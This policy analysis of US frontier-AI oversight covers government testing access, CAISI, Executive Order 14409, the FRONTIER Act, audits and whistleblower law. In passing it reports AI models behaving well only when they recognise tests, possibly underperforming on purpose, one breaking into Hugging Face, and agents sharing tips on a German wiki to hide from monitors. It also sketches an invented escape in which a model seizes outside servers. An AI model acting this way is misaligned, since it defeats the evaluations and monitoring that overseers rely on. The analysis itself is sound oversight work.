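The reply holds only if the tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that each test catches only 40% of dangerous models because half of those models recognize all three tests and behave well in them. Together, the tests then catch just under half of the dangerous models. Officials who released every model that passed would face an expected loss of about 6.5 units, so they should go back to delaying every model.

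Three similar tests are therefore worth much less than three different kinds of evidence, such as a lab trial, a record of incidents and a count of injuries. If CAISI published its methods, had outsiders validate them and kept the final say over them, as Khan suggests, testers would also be less likely to all inherit the same blind spot from the developers.

Nobody has a good measure for some risks, mainly loss of control and recursive self-improvement. More sources of information can reveal warning signs of these risks, but several tests that find none would not justify much confidence that a model is safe. Until someone shows that a test predicts how models behave in real use, a federal tester can report what it tried and what the model did, but should not call the model safe.

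## Government testing and access to unreleased models

How much federal testers can learn about a model depends largely on what the developer lets them examine. Access has roughly four levels, and each lets testers answer a question about the model's dangers that they couldn't answer at the level below.

Anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot for help with a pathogen, try some jailbreaks, and learn what an ordinary customer could get from it today. But a tester can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model was unable to answer or a safeguard blocked the answer.

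A version without safeguards resolves that ambiguity, because it shows whether the model itself could help an attacker who got past them.

The model might still be underperforming on purpose. To investigate that, testers need access to its weights and its internal activity while it works. Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 often treated audits as tests. Testers who have the weights can also train the model further to draw out abilities it isn't showing. Methods for reading internal activity are imperfect, so they produce clues more often than firm answers.

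Testing a model does not show what it has already done. Officials need the company's records and access to its staff to learn whether the model has broken out of a test before and whether anyone noticed. OpenAI employees saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no test of the model would have revealed what they had seen. Amodei has proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic plans to offer them desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly committed to something similar, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

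### What CAISI gets from developers

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta and Amazon, which also build AI models, were not among the five.

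These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and do research with the companies. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement mentions versions with reduced or missing safeguards, but not models' internals, company logs or interviews with staff. CAISI therefore seems well placed to judge what malicious users could do with a new model, but it seems to have few ways to learn whether the model has already misbehaved inside the company.

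CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total is hard to interpret because a few days of automated tests and a month of expert work could each count as one. NIST said the agreements lead companies to improve their products voluntarily, but gave no examples or count. Transformer reported that in the same month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why.

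CAISI also works with outside firms on new tests. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Two published assessments

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which covers a Chinese model with public weights, is a good example of what a government test can add. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier.

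To reach that estimate, CAISI gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumed that the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. Scoring 200 points higher roughly triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models it seemed to match on DeepSeek's figures, scored 999.

CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's public science tests to check its own setup and got the same score. DeepSeek had not invented its results, and the gap came mainly from the choice of tests. On that public test, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek got 44% and Opus got 60%. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included similar questions, which is much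 less likely with a private test.

This supports the third premise, that developers' disclosures are not reliable enough on their own, because a developer's accurate figures gave a misleading picture. However, the evidence covers only one model, and CAISI, as an American agency, has some stake in Chinese models looking weak. CAISI reduced that problem by committing to its tests in advance, but outsiders can't rerun the private tests. The report also compares general ability, and a model eight months behind could still be dangerous.

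The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, is more relevant to safety. The testers gave the model a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Like the network in the Astra test, this one had no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

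### Money and staff

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press described the funding gap as eightfold, apparently because it counted only the appropriation. Both ratios are journalists' approximations, but they imply a similar British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

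The extra money seems to improve results. In the reports where OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities, they credit CAISI with none, although most of the leading developers are American. This comparison could be unfair to CAISI, which may have passed on findings that the companies kept confidential. Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. Its advantages are money, staff and closer ties to the rest of its government.

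Congress has considered giving CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bipartisan House bill from June, would establish the center in law. Transformer reported that the bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would bring CAISI's funding to about the British level. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer reported that Democratic opposition to that provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

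### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The June 2026 order created a second testing route, for hacking ability only. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it, and NIST has only a consulting role, though CAISI will reportedly be important in practice.

Under the order, a developer finishing a model that seems unusually good at breaking into software can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure its cyber abilities with a classified set of tests and compare the results with a threshold that the government also sets. The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

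If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The public release would normally come later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government access for only three days would still be taking part.

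Thirty days is enough for automated tests and most expert testing, but too short for anything like the laboratory trial with novices. This time limit matters less for hacking tests, which testers can do entirely on computers.

The order requires protections for the developer's intellectual property and allows nondisclosure rules. Companies have good reasons to want these, but strict rules could make it harder for officials to warn anyone about what they find. The Congressional Research Service also noted that developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on money that agencies already have.

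The last part of the section on testing states that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't use this section to block a release, but they keep the powers they have under other laws. That same month, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

### The framework nobody outside can read

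The White House finished the detailed framework by the order's August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive".

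Some details of the framework have leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework applies to closed models and exempts those whose weights the developer publishes. The exemption is strange because testing before release is worth more for an open model. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The sources also described limits on company employees' use of a model during the 30-day review. If they are right, the framework restricts internal use, which the order does not mention.

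The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit has added little. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the suit in early September. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they revealed very little. In a November letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents, The Information reported.

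Outsiders therefore can't check whether the threshold is sensible, whether the evaluators are competent, or whether the NSA applies the same standard to a company the White House likes and one it is fighting. If a dangerous model is released, they can't tell whether it passed the tests, fell outside the rules or was never reviewed. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the Cato Institute, which is usually skeptical of AI regulation. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether a model is approved or blocked.

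The government has reasonable grounds for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on defending against new hacking abilities and using them. A government would want to keep that head start private. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on the answers.

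But that argument applies only to the questions and detailed results, so it doesn't justify the White House hiding the definition of a covered model, the names of participating companies or the number of reviews it has finished. Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified and makes much the same distinction.

Secrecy from the public would do less damage if someone with a security clearance checked the work. The NSA helps write the tests and then decides which models meet the threshold, so its mistakes could easily go unnoticed. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test the models. These nonprofit laboratories already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. They would report whether a model exceeded each threshold, and the NSA director would still make the decision.

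The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year, two to five times CAISI's whole budget. The laboratories would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department would pay them and the NSA is part of that department. They could still catch technical errors but would be less useful against political pressure from above.

### A bill that would require access

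In June, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the order but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). On November 10, he and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make federal review mandatory. The table compares the order with the bill as MeriTalk describes it.

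| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| What the government gets | Access to the model | Access to the model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
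| After the review | The developer decides on release | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

The information about training and safety tests would give officials some of what they could otherwise learn only from company records. For example, it could show that a developer had left a test with worrying results out of the system card. Developers would still write or select much of this material, so the NSA would need to compare it with the results of its own tests.

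The bill comes closer to licensing than OpenAI's blueprint does, because it would usually require developers to make the recommended changes before release. Someone who wants the government to have better information could support the bill's access rules but oppose that requirement.

The deadline prevents the agency from delaying a release indefinitely, but if it had too few reviewers, models would be released before their reviews were finished. The bill covers substantial modifications as well as new models. If five developers each produced four covered releases or major updates a year, the NSA would have two or three reviews running at any time. It has many hacking specialists, but it would probably need help from CAISI, the Energy Department and the health agencies to judge biological and chemical risks.

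### Voluntary or compulsory access

The main advantage of voluntary access is that it already exists. CAISI signed its agreements without waiting for Congress, and it can change them faster than Congress can amend a law. Cooperation also improves the tests, because a willing company can supply a version of the model without safeguards, explain strange results and lend an engineer when the software breaks. If compelled, the company might hand over the model on the required day but answer questions slowly while a 30-day time limit runs.

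Voluntary testing is weak because developers can refuse it. All five companies have signed with CAISI, but a company could still refuse quietly by offering access too late for a thorough test or by holding back its most worrying model. CAISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so it has little reason to complain in public. The secrecy of the White House framework may also discourage participation because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in its memo, developers can't see what the classified tests measure or check that the NSA treats every company alike.

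The voluntary approach probably makes companies cooperate, because the administration can impose export controls on the models of a company that refuses. But this pressure depends on which companies the White House favors, and a company that fears punishment may share only what it must. A statute that applied to every company would be more predictable.

Congress would have to pass a law to make access compulsory, and the American AI Security Act has only reached the committee stage. An American law would also do little about foreign developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek. CAISI can test those models without permission, but usually only after release.

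The best arrangement would probably keep the agreements for routine work and add a legal right to demand access when a developer refuses. Companies would then have less to gain from refusing, and officials would rarely need to use the power. Funding for staff should come first or at the same time, because an agency without enough staff to examine models would get little use from the right.

A new law should also cover models that companies keep for their own use. The bill requires a review before a model's release or deployment. Unless the regulations count internal use as deployment, the bill might never have required a review of Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 or the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. CAISI has already tested some unreleased models under its voluntary agreements, so a narrowly written law could cover fewer models than the agreements do.

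## Reporting duties, audits and whistleblowers

Some information that tests miss is in company records or known to staff. A law can make it available by requiring the company to report certain events, giving an outside auditor the right to examine the company, or protecting employees who speak up. The main difference is whether the account comes from the company itself, an outside auditor whom the company usually pays, or employees who may be risking their careers.

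### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The US government has tried requiring AI companies to report to it once before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industries it may need for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

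In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reports were confidential, so it is hard to judge how useful they were.

The order had a weak legal basis. Critics argued that Congress never meant a defense procurement law to be used to oversee a civilian industry, and a president was able to end the requirement without Congress. The order also required companies to report plans and test results, but not accidents.

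### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including accidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

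Under SB 53, though, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if someone is injured or killed. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so California probably had no right to a report on it. The office may share the reports it receives with the federal government but doesn't have to.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Once the law's main duties begin in January 2027, these reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Illinois goes further on audits and will require independent ones every year from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

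### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) borrows heavily from California's law but drops the condition that someone must be hurt. Under the July text from the US House of Representatives, any "loss of control" of a frontier model or any unauthorized access to its weights is a critical safety incident. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

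The duties grow with the size of the developer. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Duty | Which developers | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | Law enforcement |
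| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Commerce, and state attorneys general who sign up |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule | Commerce, and state attorneys general who sign up |
| Compliance audit | Large | Yearly | The public, Commerce, the US attorney general and participating states, with redactions |
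| Verification assessment | Very large | At least every six months | Commerce and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |

The last two rows describe checks that sound similar but differ. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that staff will investigate every security alert within 48 hours. The compliance auditor checks whether they did. The verifier, a private body that the bill calls an independent verification organization, must judge whether 48 hours is fast enough. The verifier matters more because a company that set itself easy rules could pass every audit.

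Verification would also start last. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable license being issued. The first assessment could easily come two years after the bill became law.

Companies may object that compulsory reports are compelled speech, and the objection has some force in American law. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on contested questions. Reporting the date of a break-in does not require a company to take such a position. Estimating how likely its own model is to cause a catastrophe comes closer to doing so, so the three-month summaries are more exposed to a challenge than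 the incident reports. The summaries are confidential, which helps because the company would not have to say anything to the public.

### Who gets to see the redacted parts

The bill protects trade secrets mostly by letting developers redact them from documents before publication. A developer can also remove material to protect public safety, national security, or its own cybersecurity and methods of preventing risk. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send Commerce an unredacted copy.

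That last duty is hard to reconcile with the rules for the yearly audit. Those rules require the developer to send Commerce a redacted copy and, if Commerce or the US attorney general asks for the report, to provide it "redacted consistent with" the general rules on redaction. A developer could argue that the audit rules take precedence because they are more specific, and that Commerce therefore never gets the unredacted report. Commerce could reply that the developer has published a redacted document, which triggers the duty to hand over the original.

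Commerce seems to have the better argument, because the duty to send originals makes no exception for audits. But the unredacted copy goes only to Commerce, so the attorney general would have only the redacted one. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence.

The rules for verification reports are much clearer. Commerce and the US attorney general can demand the full report and the material behind it. If federal or participating state officials think the public version is too heavily redacted, they can ask Commerce to review the redactions, and Commerce has 30 days to decide. The yearly audit has no such procedure.

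Auditors and verifiers have access to everything they reasonably need, including staff and computer systems. A developer worried about leaks can require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it makes auditors' mistakes harder to catch later.

### An invented incident

Suppose a very large developer leaves an unreleased model running experiments over a weekend. The model gets onto the internet through a badly configured network rule and takes over servers at another company for extra computing power. Those servers run software that hospitals use to calculate drug doses. A monitoring tool raises an alert on Saturday, but nobody looks at it until Monday, and an engineer confirms what happened at noon on Tuesday.

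The deadlines probably run from Tuesday, because they depend on what the developer knows. But if Saturday's alert contained enough facts for a reasonable belief, the 72 hours had started by the time someone read it. Lawyers could dispute at length whether the alert contained enough.

The developer has 24 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to tell a law enforcement agency, because wrong doses could kill patients. The bill doesn't list what this alert must contain or require the agency to share it with Commerce. If the servers had belonged to a university's history department, the developer would not yet have to tell anyone.

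**After 72 hours.** By noon on Friday, Commerce receives a confidential report with the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether the company was using the model internally. Commerce can require more by regulation, and would need to, because those facts alone don't show what went wrong. State attorneys general who have signed up also get the report. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the software company, the hospitals or the federal health agencies.

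**Within about three months**, the developer sends its next summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer also writes this summary, which has to describe the risks but not necessarily the incident.

**Within six months**, Commerce receives the verifier's report, an account that the developer did not write. It could hear from the verifier sooner, because it can order an extra assessment after an incident, and a verifier that decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds must report that within seven days. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The public gets a redacted version of the regular report within 30 days after the developer receives the full one.

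Starting no later than January 1, 2028, Congress gets a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Commerce has reviewed. If this was the only incident of the year, members might learn that one unnamed company lost control of one model. They could subpoena more information, but they would have to guess that the incident was worth investigating.

So Commerce would know within days, rather than the weeks or months that some companies took in 2026. The bill does much less to get the news to people who could protect the patients.

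### Events that never trigger a report

Many events that officials would want to know about fall outside the definition of an incident:

- A customer uses a model to attack a hospital network, and 20 patients are seriously harmed, too few to meet the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.
- A test shows that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. This is a finding about risk, so it belongs in the three-month summary, but no 72-hour deadline applies.
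- A model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception.
- A chatbot contributes to suicides one at a time.

Other cases depend on what "loss of control" means, which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to swap tips on hiding from human monitors. That could count as a loss of control, as deception that raised catastrophic risk, or as merely an embarrassing nuisance. The developer would make the first judgment, and if it decided the incident was only a nuisance, Commerce would have no report to review. A developer that wrongly failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but only if someone discovered the failure.

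If a very broad definition counted every visit to a forbidden web page, Commerce would receive a flood of trivial reports, because developers run huge numbers of agents. The bill requires Commerce to review each report from a developer, and staff who had read 300 trivial ones might skim the one that mattered. A better design would keep the 72-hour deadline for a short list of serious events and collect near misses in batches, since a pattern among them is more useful than any single case.

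### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent it confidential accounts of errors and close calls. Staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots did not trust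 the FAA with their reports because it also punishes violations, so NASA runs the system.

The FRONTIER Act offers no similar protection to people who report. An engineer who let an alert pass without checking it has good reason to keep quiet, and limited immunity could make them more willing to report the mistake. Immunity makes more sense for individuals than for companies, which might use it mainly to escape penalties by reporting their failures.

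The system would not transfer perfectly to AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report hides the person who filed it. The country has only about five leading AI developers, and a report about coding agents and a German wiki would identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without a name. Pilots also have a stronger reason to be candid than most software engineers, because they share the danger with their passengers.

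### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the bill, developers would choose and pay both their auditors and their verifiers. To limit conflicts of interest, the bill bars a developer and its yearly auditor from having any financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Verifiers must prove their independence from the AI industry to get a license. Still, a developer looking for its next verifier would notice which one had been easiest on its competitors. The bill doesn't prohibit replacing a strict verifier, although Commerce could prohibit it in its conflict-of-interest regulations.

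Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a December panel that his colleagues were weighing whether to require audits and how to handle conflicts of interest when companies pick their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure.

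The bill's main penalty for a lax verifier is the loss of its license. Commerce must write rules under which a verifier loses its license if models it approved turn out to be poorly protected, unless it had spotted the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of oversight and campaigns for it, praises the bill for making verifiers compete and holding them accountable for real-world outcomes.

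But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. With this protection, though, a verifier that is merely careless risks only its license, which it would lose after the disaster had happened.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, partly answers Schruers's question about what an audit measures. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify.

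- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited access, and roughly matches the best current practice. The auditor can conclude that the company's claims held up against what it showed.
- **Level 2** adds much more nonpublic information and looks at the company as well as its models. The auditor can judge how the company manages risk, with less reliance on its word.
- **Level 3** takes still less on trust, so the auditor can be more confident that the company has not left out something important.
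- **Level 4** is continuous and designed to withstand deception. The auditor could conclude that even a company trying to hide something had probably failed, which might be good enough for a treaty between rival countries.

The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The access rights in the FRONTIER Act look sufficient for a Level 2 audit, if developers don't use their security rules to obstruct it. No audit under the bill would rule out a determined cover-up. If each report had to state its level, an official who read "no problems found" would at least know how thorough the audit had been.

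Anthropic has suggested a looser arrangement in a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no license, and safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Without licensing, the government would lose its main way of removing a bad evaluator, and developers could choose a lenient one.

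Anthropic's approach has advantages, though. Evaluators could start work without waiting for a licensing office. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary, without Senate confirmation, would grant and revoke licenses. Given how the administration replaced CAISI's director, it is reasonable to worry that a verifier could lose its license for displeasing the White House. The bill's listed grounds for revocation and its expert panels would make that harder but not impossible.

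The two bills also differ on what the government must prove before it can stop a model. Anthropic's bill would require officials to persuade a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a temporary order for up to 45 days and justify it at a hearing afterward if the developer asked for one. Officials would therefore need good evidence earlier under Anthropic's bill, yet it would give them less control over who gathers that evidence.

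### Employees who speak up

Reports and audits miss what a company hides well, but employees often know about it. OpenAI staff knew about the German wiki for weeks before Reuters reported it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, listed whistleblower protections in its table of contents, but the bill introduced in July has none.

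*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any "member of the public", presumably including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to Commerce. But Commerce would not have to read the report, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing the employee who sent it. The channel also would not cover ordinary violations, such as a misleading audit.

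A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees would need only a reasonable belief, so an honest mistake would not remove the protection. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. Representative Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, supports Grassley's bill and may have preferred to leave the subject to it.

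The last part of that list matters most for AI. Much of what worries employees breaks no law, and a statute that protected only reports of crimes would do little for someone who thought a safety test had been rushed. Companies can fairly worry that disgruntled staff will hand over trade secrets, but a confidential report to officials is much less likely to expose those secrets than a leak to the press. The employees who spoke to Axios in November had no such law to protect them, and officials reading the story could not question them or ask for documents.

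The government cannot rely on whistleblowers for regular information, because nobody can plan when they will come forward. An employee may also see only part of a project or misunderstand what they see. A tip is most valuable when an auditor can use it to decide where to look.

### State powers and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, and protect children. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped write both the June draft and the July bill. A document she released with the draft described the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption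 of state laws* (2026). The draft's limits on states would have expired after three years, but the July bill has no expiry date.

Companies have a reasonable case for one set of rules. Otherwise, a developer could have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the federal government as well, with each using its own definition of a reportable incident. But if an administration told Commerce to ignore incident reports, a state with its own law could keep collecting them. The bill preserves part of that safeguard. Participating state attorneys general would receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state lawsuits on hold.

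States don't always use their powers either. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has not voted on the FRONTIER Act. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the US House of Representatives sent it to two committees on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a package ready for a floor vote in December.

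Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The July text allowed such orders only once a catastrophe was imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the new version would widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

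She had not published the full text by late November, so it is unclear whether the revision fixes the audit redactions, defines loss of control or restores protection for whistleblowers. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Democratic control should help a stricter version, but President Trump could still veto it. At the December panel, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who directs a privacy group that wants strong federal rules, did not expect one either.

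## Evidence of harm gathered outside the companies

A developer could report every incident it knew about and still miss many of the people its chatbot had hurt. Someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may end up in an emergency room, where nobody will tell the company. Doctors, coroners, survey teams and university researchers can find such harms with little or no help from developers. The delays in this table are approximate.

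| Source | What it can detect | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from patients and clinicians | Unexpected injuries, such as an overdose after bad advice | Days to months | Cases where nobody suspects the chatbot |
| Death and hospital records | Rises in suicides or poisonings | Months to two years | Whether the person used a chatbot |
| National surveys | Dependence, loneliness, reliance on medical advice | About a year | The dead, the very ill, and usually the cause |
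| Cyber-incident reports | Break-ins and outages | Days to months | Attacks that victims hide or never notice, and often the role of AI |
| Tests of downloadable models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Days to weeks after release | Closed models, and harm in real use |
| Academic research | Bad advice, failing safeguards, sometimes cause | Months to years | The newest models |

Only tests and academic experiments can find a danger before anyone gets hurt. The other sources count damage.

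### Records, surveys and incident databases

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a system that combines death certificates, which don't record chatbot use, with police and coroners' reports on violent deaths, including suicides. The CDC could add a question about whether investigators found chatbot conversations about suicide. Investigators would still miss conversations on phones that nobody unlocked, and the data usually take more than a year to appear.

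Surveys are better for measuring dependence and loneliness, which seldom lead to hospitalization. The Government Accountability Office's November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That shows how many young people could be affected, but not how many the advice helped or harmed.

Cause is harder to establish. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) describes a survey of 1,003 teenagers who use chatbots. Among daily users, 58% said using a chatbot felt like talking to a human, compared with 34% of less frequent users. Frequent use may make chatbots seem human, or teenagers who already see them that way may use them more, and the institute says its survey can't show which. The survey also can't compare chatbot users with other teenagers,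 because it included only users.

The CDC already asks high school students about their mental health. About 42% reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). If the same survey asked about chatbot use, researchers could compare users with nonusers. They would have to question the same students more than once to learn whether the sadness or the chatbot use came first.

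Hospitals must tell the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days when a breach exposes the records of 500 or more patients. These reports can reveal a rise in attacks, but they count exposed records rather than delayed operations, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

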